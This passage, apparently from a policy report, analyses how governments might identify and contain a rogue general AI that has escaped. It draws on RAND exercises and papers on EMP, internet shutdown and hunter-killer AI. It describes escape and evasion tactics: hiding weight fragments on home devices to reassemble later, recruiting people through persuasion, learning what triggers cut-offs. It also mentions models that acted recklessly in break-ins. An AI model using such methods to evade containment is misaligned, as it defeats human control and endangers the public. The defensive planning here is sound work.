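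If a general AI escaped from a government's covert project, politics would further delay the response. The first people to know would work for that government, and warning other countries would mean admitting that it had broken the agreement. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. A rogue AI would give off no signal that foreign instruments could recognise as easily as radiation, and two days might be most of the time available to stop it.

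### Working out who is attacking

Officials who notice an attack might blame the wrong enemy. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which a total of 50 people, including current and former American officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

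The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict and deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the response.

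Some measures made sense regardless of who was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. But many players thought that existing capabilities would be inadequate, and that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI once it had spread so far. They wanted backup systems for essential services, communications that the AI could not have compromised, and a private channel to Beijing set up in advance.

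A two-hour exercise cannot show whether any of these measures would work. The organisers also made the problem easier by telling the players, in the second half, who the attacker was. Anthropic had complete records of its own models and still changed its assessment of the break-ins. In July it thought they were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

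A narrow-only regime would help here, since American and Chinese inspectors would already be working together and would have lists of chips to check. It could also make suspicion worse, because each government would know that general AI was banned and might assume that a rival had built the rogue system and was using it deliberately.

### After it has spread worldwide

Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" when they discuss how to stop a rogue AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he examines three such options that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

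The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that produces sudden high voltages in wires and electronics. At its strongest, the pulse could put 500 volts through a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless metal building would reduce that to about 50 volts, and large data centres may have similar protection. Without trying it, nobody can know how much equipment would fail.

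One nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses might cripple the power grids that people need while leaving shielded machines running. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and fire back. Vermeer doubts that this option is workable.

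Another option is to shut down the internet, which would slow a rogue AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. Officials could try to disable the system that finds routes between networks, but they would need control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. The system that turns website names into numerical addresses is an easier target, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. Disabling it would make most name lookups fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

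Cutting physical connections would be more thorough, but there are over 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but not satellites or private cables. Vermeer also points out that a shutdown only contains the rogue AI. People would then have to remove it from millions of machines without the internet to coordinate the work.

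The last option is to use specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" would search each system for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, though still highly speculative. A hunter/killer with tight limits might lose to the rogue AI, but one with enough freedom to win might itself escape control. The hunter/killer's main advantage over the rogue AI is that it could openly use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from many machines.

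Such tools would also conflict with the regime. Digital vermin have to rewrite themselves to survive, and a system's ability to modify its own functions is one of the traits the Sanders–Casar bill would ban. Even with an exemption, a narrow hacking tool would probably struggle in unfamiliar networks, where the general attacker would be strongest.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that prevention and advance planning are therefore essential. He considered emergency action by one country and left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and joint action by many governments, both of which a working treaty would make easier.

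Even successful containment might not last. Gruetzemacher describes how a rogue AI could hide pieces of its weights on phones and home computers, along with a small program that monitors the news. When governments began to reconnect their networks, the program would reassemble the system. The system would then have information about how its first attempt had failed. The surest remedy is to keep the networks disconnected or replace the equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do this unless the disaster had come close to destroying humanity. After a few quiet months, they would badly want their networks back.

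### Who has the advantage

Defenders would begin with far more computing power. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents and a rogue AI took over 1% of them, it would have two million, four times as many as a covert project with 500,000. Defenders would still have 198 million, or 99 times as many as the rogue AI. But they would waste much of this advantage, because running a weather model or a medical scanner on more chips does not help stop an intruder. Defenders could use far more of it if they had frozen general models, which could read logs, write software fixes and check machines.

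Physical control is a more dependable advantage. A rogue AI needs electricity, working chips and someone or something to repair them. Without large numbers of general-purpose robots, people would do most of the repairs and could refuse. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, argue that even a superintelligence must obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. A power station that needs a person to turn a physical key is safe from an attacker with only a network connection.

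According to Gruetzemacher, safeguards of this kind would push a rogue AI towards riskier methods, such as persuading people. If, to use invented numbers, one person in 1,000 agreed to help it and one in 20 reported the approach, the AI could expect about 50 reports for each helper it recruited. The real ratio would be lower because a very persuasive system could choose its targets better and pretend to be human, but recruiting people would still expose it to discovery.

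The attacker's greatest advantage is being able to choose where to strike. If a country has 1,000 essential networks and each independently has a 99.9% chance of resisting an attack, the chance that all of them hold is 37% (0.999^1000). Operators can restore a single breached network, and breaching one would not give the attacker control of the country. But a general system could combine a break-in with blackmail, fraud and false orders, while each narrow defence is built to detect one kind of threat. It could also threaten to release a pathogen, which network security would not stop.

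Speed makes this worse, because software can act in seconds, while officials need hours to agree that something is wrong and perhaps days to agree on what to do. Automatic cut-offs would shorten the delay. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have them, and Gruetzemacher thinks governments could install similar ones for AI now with little political difficulty. Cut-offs work better against accidents than against deliberate attacks, because an intelligent opponent can learn what triggers them.

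Stronger defences could eventually make a ban on general AI much less necessary. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that defences able to stop a superintelligence would also stop one that obeyed a dictator or a criminal. Nobody has built such defences, and nobody can test them against a superintelligence until one exists. Protecting power, food and communications is still worthwhile, because it would also limit the damage from ordinary cyberattacks and from an emergency shutdown. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes resilience the priority however quickly general AI arrives.

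### How dangerous a leak would be

The chance of stopping a rogue AI depends most on how capable it is. The estimates below are judgements, and they assume a freeze with a few years of preparation before the AI escapes.

| Chance that governments stop it | General AI at expert level | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after it escapes | 50% | 10% |
| After it has spread, if they failed earlier | 15% | 2% |
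| At either time | 58% | 12% |

If a third of rogue systems escaped at expert level and the rest as superintelligences, governments would stop about 27% of them. A leak wouldn't necessarily be 27% less dangerous than general AI in an unregulated race, because forecasters who estimate the risk from general AI presumably already assume that people would fight back. Defenders in a race would also have stronger AI systems, though some of those might be misaligned too, so their help would be unreliable.

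Suppose governments would stop 20% of rogue systems in a race and 27% under the regime. A rogue AI developed despite the regime would then be about 91% as dangerous as the same system in a race (73 ÷ 80). If good preparation let governments under the regime stop 40%, the figure would fall to 75%. If they could stop only 12% because they lacked strong general AI, it would rise to 110%, meaning the system would be more dangerous than in a race.

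These figures apply only to rogue systems. A government that controlled its forbidden AI would defend it rather than help others shut it down, and after a breakdown several governments might be racing again. A reasonable central estimate for all leaks is therefore that general AI beyond the permitted level would bring back about 90% of the risk it would have posed without a regime (range 75% to 110%). Under a strict rule the figure would be closer to 100%, because defenders would have given up the general models that could search for the intruder. Under a superintelligence ban it might be 85%, because defenders would still have legal human-level AI.
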